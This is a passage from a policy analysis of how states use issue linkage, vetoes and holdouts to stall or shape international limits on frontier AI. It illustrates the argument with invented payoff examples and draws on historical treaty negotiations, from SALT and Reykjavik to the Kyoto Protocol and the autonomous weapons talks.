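A follower that would refuse a pause might accept one if the leader compensated it, but governments seldom pay each other cash for arms limits. They are more likely to offer a concession on another issue. Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. A principal can use it to make a deal possible, or to withhold one that the other side wants.

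Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observe that most well-known attempts at linkage have been efforts by countries to extend their bargaining or veto power from one area into others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they add a second motive, mutual gain, because two countries that would each lose on one issue may both benefit from settling two together. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, finds that adding an issue can create room for a deal, give one side a gain at the other's expense, or destroy a deal that was within reach. Linking the same pair of AI issues can have all three effects.

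### A compute cap and looser chip exports

Suppose principal A controls the supply of advanced AI chips and restricts their export, and principal B wants to buy them. They are discussing a compute cap and looser export controls. The invented numbers below give each side's gain or loss compared with no agreement, with A's listed first.

| | Cap alone | Looser controls alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
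| Mutual trade | 6, −2 | −3, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Holding out | 6, 1 | −3, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Broken deal | 6, 1 | −7, 5 | −1, 6 |

In the mutual trade, B would refuse the cap by itself and A would refuse to loosen its chip controls for nothing. Both measures together give each side a gain of 3. A could also pay B cash to accept the cap, but loosening the controls is more efficient because A loses only 3 and B gains 5. If A can loosen the controls partway, B breaks even at 40 percent, and A gains 4.8. Anything between 40 percent and full loosening leaves both better off than no deal. The package therefore makes the cap acceptable to B, but the two sides must now bargain over how far A loosens the controls.

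When B is holding out, it would gain 1 from the cap alone and needs no compensation. It insists on the package because the package is worth 6. Suppose that each year without a cap carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, and ignore discounting. B refuses the cap for a year, and if A has not given in by then, B drops its demand and signs. Write p for the chance that A gives in. B gains by waiting if

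0.9 × [6p + (1 − p)] > 1

This holds whenever p is above about 2 percent. B risks little by waiting because the cap alone is worth little to it, while A has more to lose. Refusing the package for a year and then accepting it benefits A only if B is more than 11 percent likely to drop its demand first. If each side would also lose a further 10 in a catastrophe, B needs a 24 percent chance of success and A needs 48 percent.

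The cap alone would give A 6 and B 1. If looser controls reduce A's payoff by 7, A loses 1 from the package and will never accept it, however long B waits. If B never drops its demand for looser controls, they forgo the cap and both get nothing.

B may not know whether A would lose 3 or 7 from looser controls, and A has a reason to claim the higher figure either way. If B's demand is final, B does better to insist on it whenever it thinks the chance of the smaller loss is above one in six. At one in five, B can expect 1.2 from insisting and 1 from signing the cap, so a small gain for B can justify a large risk of wrecking the agreement. If B insists, the two sides together can expect only 1.8, compared with 7 from the cap alone.

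A smaller demand would be safer. Even if A would lose 7 by meeting the full demand, it would accept loosening the controls by half, which would leave A with 2.5 and B with 3.5. Both would do better if A instead signed the cap and paid B 3 in cash, leaving A with 3 and B with 4. A staller that asks for a concession that would hurt the giver more than it helps the receiver is either mistaken about the harm or wants something that money cannot buy.

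Package deals also take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, treat the decision to link issues as a strategic choice and note that early writers on linkage stressed its transaction costs. Officials who understand training runs would have to bargain alongside officials who license semiconductor exports, and any delay on one subject would hold up the other.

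### Why nobody may propose the package

Even when a package would benefit both sides, each may be afraid to suggest it. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that a rival may take an offer to link issues as a sign of weakness. Suppose B does not know whether A values the cap at 6 or at 2. If A valued the cap at 2, it would not give up export controls it values at 3 to get it. A's offer therefore shows B that A values the cap at 6, and B can hold out for almost 3 more.

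If A foresees this, it may keep quiet. B has a similar reason not to admit that it would sign in exchange for chips. Neither side then proposes the package, though both would accept it, and an outsider could easily mistake their silence for deadlock. A mediator can help because a third party's proposal doesn't reveal how eager either side is.

Demands may work differently from offers. In the model in Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), states that bargain over two issues can show their resolve merely by stating what they want, which they cannot do with a single issue. A threat over one issue is most convincing when the target seems highly resolved on that issue and not unresolved on the other, probably because the threatening state has passed up an easier gain elsewhere. If state B presses state A on chips even though A seems firmer on chips than on tariffs, A has some reason to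 believe that B cares about chips. But clearer signals do not always prevent war. In the model, war can become more likely when the target is less likely to be willing to fight.

Morrow and Trager both write about crises, in which the alternative to a deal may be war. Talks on AI limits have so far been slower and less dramatic, so each side has more time to test what the other wants. A single offer should therefore reveal less, though each side is still tempted to wait for the other to make it.

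### Farm trade and military alliances

Trade negotiations provide the largest body of evidence on linkage. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) examines American efforts to open the Japanese and European farm markets between 1970 and 1999. Davis analysed 267 cases, 153 with Japan and 114 with the European Union, each covering one commodity in one negotiation. She graded each result as no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored the link between farming and other sectors from 0 (talks on agriculture alone) to 3 (a firm all-or-nothing package).

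With other factors held constant, going from no link to the strongest link raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points (plus or minus 11) for Japan and by 41 points for the EU. The most severe American threats raised the predicted chance by 38 points for Japan and had no clear effect on the EU.

Davis attributes the result to domestic politics. Farmers fight hard against imports, while manufacturers usually ignore farm talks. A package deal gives manufacturers a reason to get involved, because they lose their own gains if the farm talks fail. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), drafted a single text covering every subject in the Uruguay Round. Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports. In the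 1998 Asia-Pacific talks, by contrast, each country could choose which sectors to open. Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its business lobby stayed largely silent. Chip makers could similarly lobby for a compute cap if it came with looser export controls.

The numbers probably overstate the effect of linkage alone. Davis measured how firmly a negotiation's rules tied issues together, not whether anyone offered a particular trade. She gave the Uruguay Round the top score, and about 47 of her cases come from it. Those cases shared the same deadlines, governments and final bargain, so they amount to far fewer than 47 independent tests.

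Rules still seem to affect whether a link is believable. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2000) use "tie-in" to mean a requirement that an agreement cover several issues. The Uruguay Round had such a requirement from the start. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments could choose among ten separate agreements, so a country that disliked the farm proposals could sign the rest. Davis repeated her main finding in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), the article that grew out of the working paper, and concluded that institutions make linkage more effective by making it more credible.

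The same tie-in let a minority of countries hold up the whole round. At the Brussels meeting in December 1990, Latin American countries walked out and refused to negotiate on anything until the United States, the EU and Japan accepted substantial farm reform. The meeting failed because of the deadlock over farming. The Latin American countries eventually got some of the reform they wanted, including a 20 percent cut in European domestic farm subsidies, but governments did not sign the final agreement until April 1994, more than three years after the meeting. That delay was tolerable for tariffs, but in the example above, three more years without a cap would carry about a 27 percent chance of catastrophe.

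Research on military alliances comes closer to testing the effect of linkage offers. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combined records of European alliance treaties with accounts of failed negotiations from diplomatic histories. Most earlier research covered only signed treaties, so it could not show whether failed talks had also included an offer to link issues. Poast matched negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar ones that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. After allowing for offers that historians may have left out of their accounts of failed talks, he put the effect at no more than 23 points.

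Of 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, only 12 included an offer of trade and eight an offer of aid, which fits Morrow's view that states are reluctant to make such offers. From 1815 to 1859, before trade agreements became a normal tool of European diplomacy, a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. The sample is too small to trust that figure, but it makes sense that the effect was negative in this period, because a concession that the other side does not value cannot bring about an agreement and may look like an attempt to extract something.

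Trade terms also seem to have helped alliances last. When states caught between two rivals had alliances that included trade provisions, they were invaded less often and their allies broke the terms less often. A developer or state that could lose its chip supply by breaking a compute cap would have a similar reason to comply.

### Kissinger's linkage, 1969 to 1972

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage an explicit part of American policy towards the Soviet Union. They believed Moscow wanted talks on strategic arms, and hoped to trade progress in those talks for Soviet help elsewhere, especially in Vietnam. In early 1969 they therefore delayed setting a date for the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT).

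Nixon and Kissinger's own government undercut their attempt to link arms talks to other issues. In a May 1969 note to Nixon, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger pointed out that Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, acting on instructions, had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States hoped to discuss a date and place for the talks soon. Nixon had not yet decided how to proceed. After hearing this, the Soviets had less reason to make concessions in exchange for talks that part of the American government was already eager to hold. SALT opened that November without a settlement in Vietnam.

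A narrower package of SALT, access to West Berlin and a summit did better. *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, from the Office of the Historian, records that Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed the three together in secret talks that began in January 1971. American files on Berlin from this period refer repeatedly to "slowdown instructions", so Washington at times deliberately held back one negotiation while others continued. The results, listed in Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, were an agreed approach to SALT in May 1971, an agreement on Berlin in September, the announcement of a summit in October and the summit in May 1972.

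The Soviet Union had its own strong reason to reach an agreement on Berlin. West Germany had signed a treaty in 1970 that accepted the borders of postwar Europe, but it would not ratify the treaty without a satisfactory Berlin agreement. The Soviet Union wanted that ratification and could not get it by waiting for American officials to change their minds.

Washington also used linkage within SALT. The Soviet Union had pressed for a treaty on missile defences alone, which would have stopped an American programme it feared. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Nixon administration spent three years tying limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. In 1972 it got both, though the treaty on defences had no end date and the offensive freeze was to last only five years. This is probably the clearest success for linkage in the period. Moscow wanted limits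 on American defences, and only Washington could grant them.

Kissinger's critics can reply that Moscow wanted better relations anyway, partly because it feared China. Even the State Department historians' own study of the 1972 summit (Noring, Mabon and colleagues, 1985) lists "Increasing Soviet Receptivity" alongside American pressure in its account of how the meeting came about. Moscow also passed up an obvious chance to use linkage itself. Two weeks before the summit, the United States mined the harbour at Haiphong, the main port of the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam. Soviet leaders protested but still received Nixon on schedule. Refusing to meet him would have put the arms agreements at risk for a demand he was unlikely to grant.

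Nixon and Kissinger linked trade to security selectively. They got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. They resisted calls to do the same with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although the threat to American textile makers was similar.

### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan came close to agreeing to remove intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. They also discussed halving their strategic arsenals. Gorbachev made all of this depend on limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. He wanted testing confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

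On 28 February 1987, four and a half months after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and placed no limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

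The demand failed for reasons that match the broken deal in the table. Reagan valued SDI more than the missile treaty, so he preferred no agreement to the package. Withholding the treaty also hurt Moscow, because American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Earlier in 1986 Gorbachev had signaled that he might accept a separate missile deal, so Washington had reason to expect that he would do so again.

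Whether the demand was a stall is less certain. Gorbachev had a reasonable argument for linking SDI to deep cuts in strategic weapons, since even an imperfect defence is more useful against a smaller arsenal. The argument was much weaker for missiles based in Europe, and he dropped the link for those first. Moscow's fear of SDI was also fading. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued publicly that such a defence would not work and that Moscow should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to SDI. The Soviet Union kept its link between strategic cuts and missile defence until September 1989, and signed a treaty on strategic weapons with the United States in 1991.

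Gorbachev lost little by dropping the link, because the missile deal was still available and the delay had been short. An AI developer or state might lose more from a similar delay. A rival's lead can change a great deal in four and a half months, and the other side may no longer want the deal it offered at the start of the standoff.

### Chips and shared benefits in return for safety limits

The best-developed proposal to offer chips in exchange for AI limits borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation system. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an international AI agency that would inspect how countries regulate frontier AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that pass inspection to import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research, access and benefit-sharing, much as the International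 Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power.

The offer could be persuasive because few suppliers can make it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Tying chips to safety limits is also more natural than tying them to fishing rights, for example, because a supplier has an obvious reason to ask how a buyer will use the chips.

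The main objection to trading chips for a compute cap is that the supplier gives up its leverage when it delivers the chips. A government can abandon the cap in a day and keep using the chips for years. Suppose A delivers all the chips in the mutual trade at the start. B then has its gain of 5 and would gain up to 2 more by dropping the cap, and A has given up 3 for very little.

Delivering the chips in instalments reduces this danger. Over ten years, B loses 0.2 a year from the cap and gains 0.5 a year from the chips. If B breaks the cap, it avoids the 0.2 loss that year but gives up a net gain of 0.3 in every later year, so it has a reason to comply until the last delivery. This works only if A notices the breach and can stop the shipments before B gains a decisive advantage. Looser export controls make that harder because they add to the computing power B could use to cheat. In Gan's model,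 a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up too fast for a pause to hold unless monitoring becomes cheaper. An offer of chips large enough to get B to sign could therefore make the limit unenforceable.

Chips that need regular permission to keep running would let the supplier take back what it has given. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. One design would put small security blocks on each chip, with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works and that only a new licence can renew. The idea has not been tested in a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. A could keep control more simply by renting B time on computers in A's data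 centres, but B would then depend on a rival for its AI industry.

Delay also weakens the offer. Ansari warns that chip-making will not stay this concentrated, and that the period in which hardware controls are practical may last about as long as it takes to develop them. If B's own chip industry makes imports worth 1 less to B each year, the package in the mutual trade is worth nothing to B after three years. If both sides expect this, the supplier should trade its chips for limits early, while the buyer has a reason to wait, although it goes without the chips in the meantime.

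A leader could promise a follower a share of AI revenue, or access to medical and scientific advances, without adding to the follower's capacity to train models as chips would. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, the follower is more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. But most of the shared benefits would arrive late, after the leader had pulled further ahead, and the follower would have to trust the leader to deliver them. The follower would therefore run the risk of betrayal first, whereas with chips the supplier does. A package that combined modest chip deliveries now with a share of later benefits would divide that risk between them.

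### When insisting on a package pays

Using linkage to stall works best for a principal that wants the limit much less than the other side does. B could justify holding out with only a 2 percent chance of success because the cap alone was worth just 1 to it. If the cap were worth 6 to B, as it is to A, B would need a chance of about 13 percent, even though looser controls would still add 5.

A limit on AI is harder to use as leverage when both sides fear the same risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. On subjects such as the reliability of AI systems, each government may have enough reason to act without a reward. The overlap is weaker evidence that they would accept a compute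 cap, which would burden both countries far more than better documentation or testing. The paper also relies on documents collected in April 2024, before the United States revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material.

The stall also depends on keeping the two issues together. Suppose A could loosen its export controls in return for a secure supply of rare minerals worth 4. A would gain 1 from that trade, and B would have its chips. B would then have no reason to refuse the cap, which is still worth 1 to it, and A would end up with 7 instead of the 3 it gets from the package. A principal facing a demand for linkage should therefore look for another forum to settle the added issue, while the staller has to prevent a separate deal that it might otherwise welcome.

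Finally, A must believe that B will not drop the demand. In the hold-out example, A concedes now only if it puts the chance of B dropping the demand within a year below 11 percent. Gorbachev could not convince the other side of this in 1986, and the Nixon administration stopped being believed in 1969 as soon as its officials began to talk about dates. A public pledge, a hostile legislature or a rule that the parties must sign everything at once could make B's demand more believable. Each would also make it harder for B to retreat if A turned out to lose 7 from looser controls.

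## Blocking by veto and staying outside

When two parties negotiate, either can stall by refusing, because an agreement needs both. With more parties, the power of any one to stall depends on the decision rule and on how much the others need it to take part.

### Consensus, votes and open agreements

Suppose that each state in a negotiation has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposed limit, independently of the others. Two states will both accept it 64 percent of the time. Under consensus, where one objection is enough to block the limit, five states will agree only 33 percent of the time. If three of the five votes are enough to adopt it, it will pass 94 percent of the time. Consensus is much harder in large groups, even when each state is very unlikely to object. If each of 128 states has a 1 percent chance of objecting, at least one will object 72 percent of the time.

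Real governments often share reasons for accepting or refusing, so consensus works somewhat better than this. But a veto also lets the least willing state hold out until the text is weak enough for it to accept. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator in this way.

Under majority voting, no single state can veto a treaty's text, but an outvoted state can still refuse to join, because a treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it. A state can also stay out of an agreement open to whoever is willing. In either case, it cannot stop the others from going ahead, and it may not want to, since it can free-ride on their restraint.

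### A free-riding example

Each of five states can accept a limit on its AI development. A state that accepts loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state accepts alone, because it would lose 1.5 overall. Signatories keep the limit only while it leaves them better off than having no limit.

| States that accept | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
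| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | none outside |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by keeping the limit, so they drop it, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth member would gain by leaving, getting 3 instead of 1.5, because the other three still benefit from the limit and keep it.

Every state would rather be one of the two outsiders than one of the three signatories. A state that is due to be the third signatory gains by refusing permanently if there is more than a one in six chance that another state will take its place. If several states reason this way, they may all wait, in a war of attrition over who has to join.

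The economist Scott Barrett reached the general result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), where he called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. When costs and benefits are constant, as they are here, the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members gain from the limit. Changing the cost in the example shows why Barrett was pessimistic.

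| Cost of accepting | Stable number of signatories | Total gain to the five states | Total gain if all five accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Few of the five states sign when cooperation would help most, and all five join only when the limit is so burdensome that they gain very little from it.

The example assumes that an outsider merely fails to contribute. An outsider close to the frontier of AI could also cause a catastrophe. If the limit gave no protection unless all five states accepted it, an outsider would get 0 instead of 3. States would no longer gain by free-riding, but each would have a veto and could demand concessions in return for signing.

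### Minimum participation

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until a certain number of states have joined. If the five states require all five to ratify, each chooses between a payoff of 2.5 with the limit and 0 without it, so all of them join. AI companies that promise to slow down only if their rivals do rely on the same logic.

The clause works only if the signatories would really abandon the limit when one state stays out. If four states went ahead anyway, each would get 1.5. If the fifth state expects them to waive the clause, it can refuse to sign and hope to get 4.

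A clause that everyone believes creates a different problem, because it gives the last state to sign a veto. That state's signature is worth 2.5 to each of the other four, so it could demand up to 10 in total. If the others could credibly go ahead without it, its signature would add only 1 to each of their payoffs, and it could demand at most 4. Lowering the threshold from five signatories to four also removes the single-state veto, but one state then gets a free ride and the total gain falls from 12.5 to 10.

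Russia benefited from such a clause in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would move faster on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

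### Pakistan and the fissile material talks

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and decides by consensus. In 1995 it agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. For years, disputes over other subjects, such as weapons in space, kept the talks from starting properly. In May 2009 the members adopted a programme of work that included the ban. Pakistan joined that consensus but then blocked the procedural decisions needed to start the talks, and has opposed them ever since.

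Pakistan objects that a ban on future production of fissile material would lock in India's larger stock, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date locked in the results of earlier tests. It also points to a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporters to let India buy foreign fuel for its civilian reactors, which leaves more Indian uranium available for weapons. Pakistan wants a treaty that also covers existing stocks.

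Pakistan brought more plutonium-producing reactors into operation at Khushab while it blocked the talks. This fits a strategy of delaying to grow stronger, but the talks may also be deadlocked because the states with the largest stocks have shown little interest in giving them up.

Supporters of the ban could have negotiated elsewhere, but they had little to gain from it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already declared that they no longer produced such material for weapons. A treaty without Pakistan would probably not have attracted India either, so it would have bound mostly states that had already stopped. Pakistan's veto has lasted partly because the other states need Pakistan to take part, whichever forum they use.

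### India and the test ban treaty

India's veto over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lasted about three weeks. The Conference on Disarmament had negotiated the treaty since 1994, and in August 1996 India refused to let the conference adopt the text. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and complained that the treaty would let them keep improving their weapons without test explosions.

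Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

The treaty kept its rule for entry into force when it moved to the Assembly. It takes effect only after all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors have ratified it. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that the rule put pressure on a country that did not want to join, but the rule also gave India a lasting veto over whether the treaty takes effect.

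Thirty years later, nine of the 44 states still keep the treaty from taking effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each can cite the other eight as a reason to wait, so it is hard to tell which would ratify if the rest did.

The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring network operates, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. But on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, so the holdouts have blocked the measure that would do most to settle a suspicion of cheating.

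### Banning landmines without the major powers

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines avoided both a consensus rule and a list of states that had to join. They had first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but in May 1996 those members agreed only to tighter restrictions. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a full ban.

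The states that drafted the landmine treaty in Oslo could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and for more time to comply. It could not get these terms, so it withdrew. The others went ahead, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, and it entered into force in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed outside and held most of the mines that remained. Russia has since used mines widely in Ukraine. In 2025 five of its neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

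The landmine treaty could still do a lot of good without the major powers, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own people. A coalition of states without nuclear weapons has no comparable way to protect itself from nuclear war. Finke counts 95 signatories to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. A limit on frontier AI that left out the leading developers would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine treaty.

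### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports that Russia argues existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States prefers legally non-binding rules, and SpaceWar quotes an American official who told a meeting before the convention's December 2021 review conference that a non-binding code of conduct was the best way forward.

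Supporters of a treaty have also tried the General Assembly. In December 2024 it passed a resolution by 166 votes to three, but the text provided only for informal consultations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. The sponsors evidently weakened their own resolution even though they could have outvoted the objectors, probably because they wanted the military powers to take part later. A 2025 resolution, described by Stop Killer Robots (2025), then urged the CCW's members to complete their work, returning the issue to a forum where any member could block it. The United States called the CCW's expert group the best forum for the subject.

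Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiations by September 2026. Because the convention works by consensus, this majority did not control the text. Russia and the United States insisted on changes to the expert group's final report that removed its references to the design and development of the weapons. That precedent is discouraging for AI limits, since a cap on training would restrict development itself.

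In October the General Assembly voted 163 to five to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

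The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines for autonomous weapons, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The compromise reached on 21 November gives the parties two years, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the new mandate also requires consensus, so any party can block that recommendation too.

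The American position looks more like deadlock over a binding treaty than stalling. Washington has asked for non-binding rules for at least five years and has not publicly offered to accept stronger ones in exchange for anything. Russia has shown even less interest in a bargain. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats involved in the talks thought Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith, whereas the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. Meanwhile, both countries can keep developing the weapons.

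Consensus also helps states that object more quietly. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all preferred a document without the legal force of a treaty. China abstained in October, though Antena 3 lists it among the states that expressed support for, or at least openness to, a new protocol in November. As long as Russia was willing to take the blame, none of these countries had to reveal whether it would have blocked a treaty itself.

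The majority could copy the landmine campaign and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did again with cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might discourage sales and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries building the most advanced ones.

### Which states an AI limit can do without

The United States and China each have a veto over any effective agreement to stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), whichever forum adopts it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

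Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. In its view, the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses to, and China cannot let outsiders examine confidential models and training processes. The argument about the United States is incomplete, because domestic regulation would not slow Chinese developers, and a US government that came to fear a race could want a treaty for that reason alone. China's objection would be harder to overcome even if Beijing became much more worried about AI, because inspections would be just as intrusive.

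Smaller states have much less power to block a limit if the signatories control something those states need. In the five-state example, a fourth state gets 3 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. It will join if staying out also means losing chip access worth more than 1.5, and the signatories can cut off that access without its consent. Barrett gave a similar explanation for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Access to the American and Chinese markets could serve the same purpose as access to chips.

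Population and military strength are poor guides to which states the signatories can ignore. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. If Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to enforce the export controls, the signatories' threat to withhold chips would be much weaker. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state, but the draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear material.

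Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating AI chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial. If delay lets the chips spread, more governments may be able to veto an agreement. With an 80 percent chance that each state accepts, as assumed earlier, the chance of agreement falls from 64 percent when two states are indispensable to 41 percent when four are. Delay can also make a more intrusive agreement necessary. According to Scher and colleagues, a ban on large training runs may be enough before dangerous systems exist, but afterwards governments would also have to control how people run those systems.

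### Vetoes inside the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), slightly less than some leading models used at the time. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. An Executive Council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

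This arrangement keeps 190 other governments from blocking decisions, but it gives the United States and China many chances to do so. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 operations, so either country could hold up the other's permitted AI work to get a concession on something else. A surprise inspection of a suspected site also needs the council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The other would still have its intelligence services and the technical body's data, but if it distrusted the veto, it might turn to the draft's last-resort measures, which include sabotage and military strikes.

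If the council cannot reach consensus, the existing limits stay in force, so a country that wants to resume the race cannot block decisions until the limits lapse. But an unchanged limit can become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years a run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 operations today. The draft bans much of the research behind this trend, but secret or accidental progress could continue, and a country that benefited from it could veto a lower limit. The head of the technical body can tighten the limit at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council approves.

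The draft would deny chips to countries that stay out and allow attacks on projects that appear to be building superintelligence. These threats may bring in a small state with no chip industry, but they are much less convincing against Russia, France or India, which have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if joining serves their interests. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

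### Who controls the exit

The draft has no end date, so once it is in force, both council members must agree to lift the limit. The country that prefers the freeze can keep it by refusing every proposal to relax it. Finke recommends nearly the opposite rule for a cap on training compute. A new organization would spend up to five years proposing conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could either agree to extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end.

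Under that rule, a country that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to expire could use the remaining time to prepare for a surge in training. The country that had prepared most would then gain most from a failure to agree. The deadline could still push the parties towards an agreement if they all feared an unrestricted race, but if only one did, the others could demand concessions from it in return for the extension.

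Finke also suggests letting a designated subset of the signatories approve the next phase. This would stop a small NATO member from holding up the rest. The United States and China would each keep a veto unless left out of the subset, and a country left out could then withdraw.

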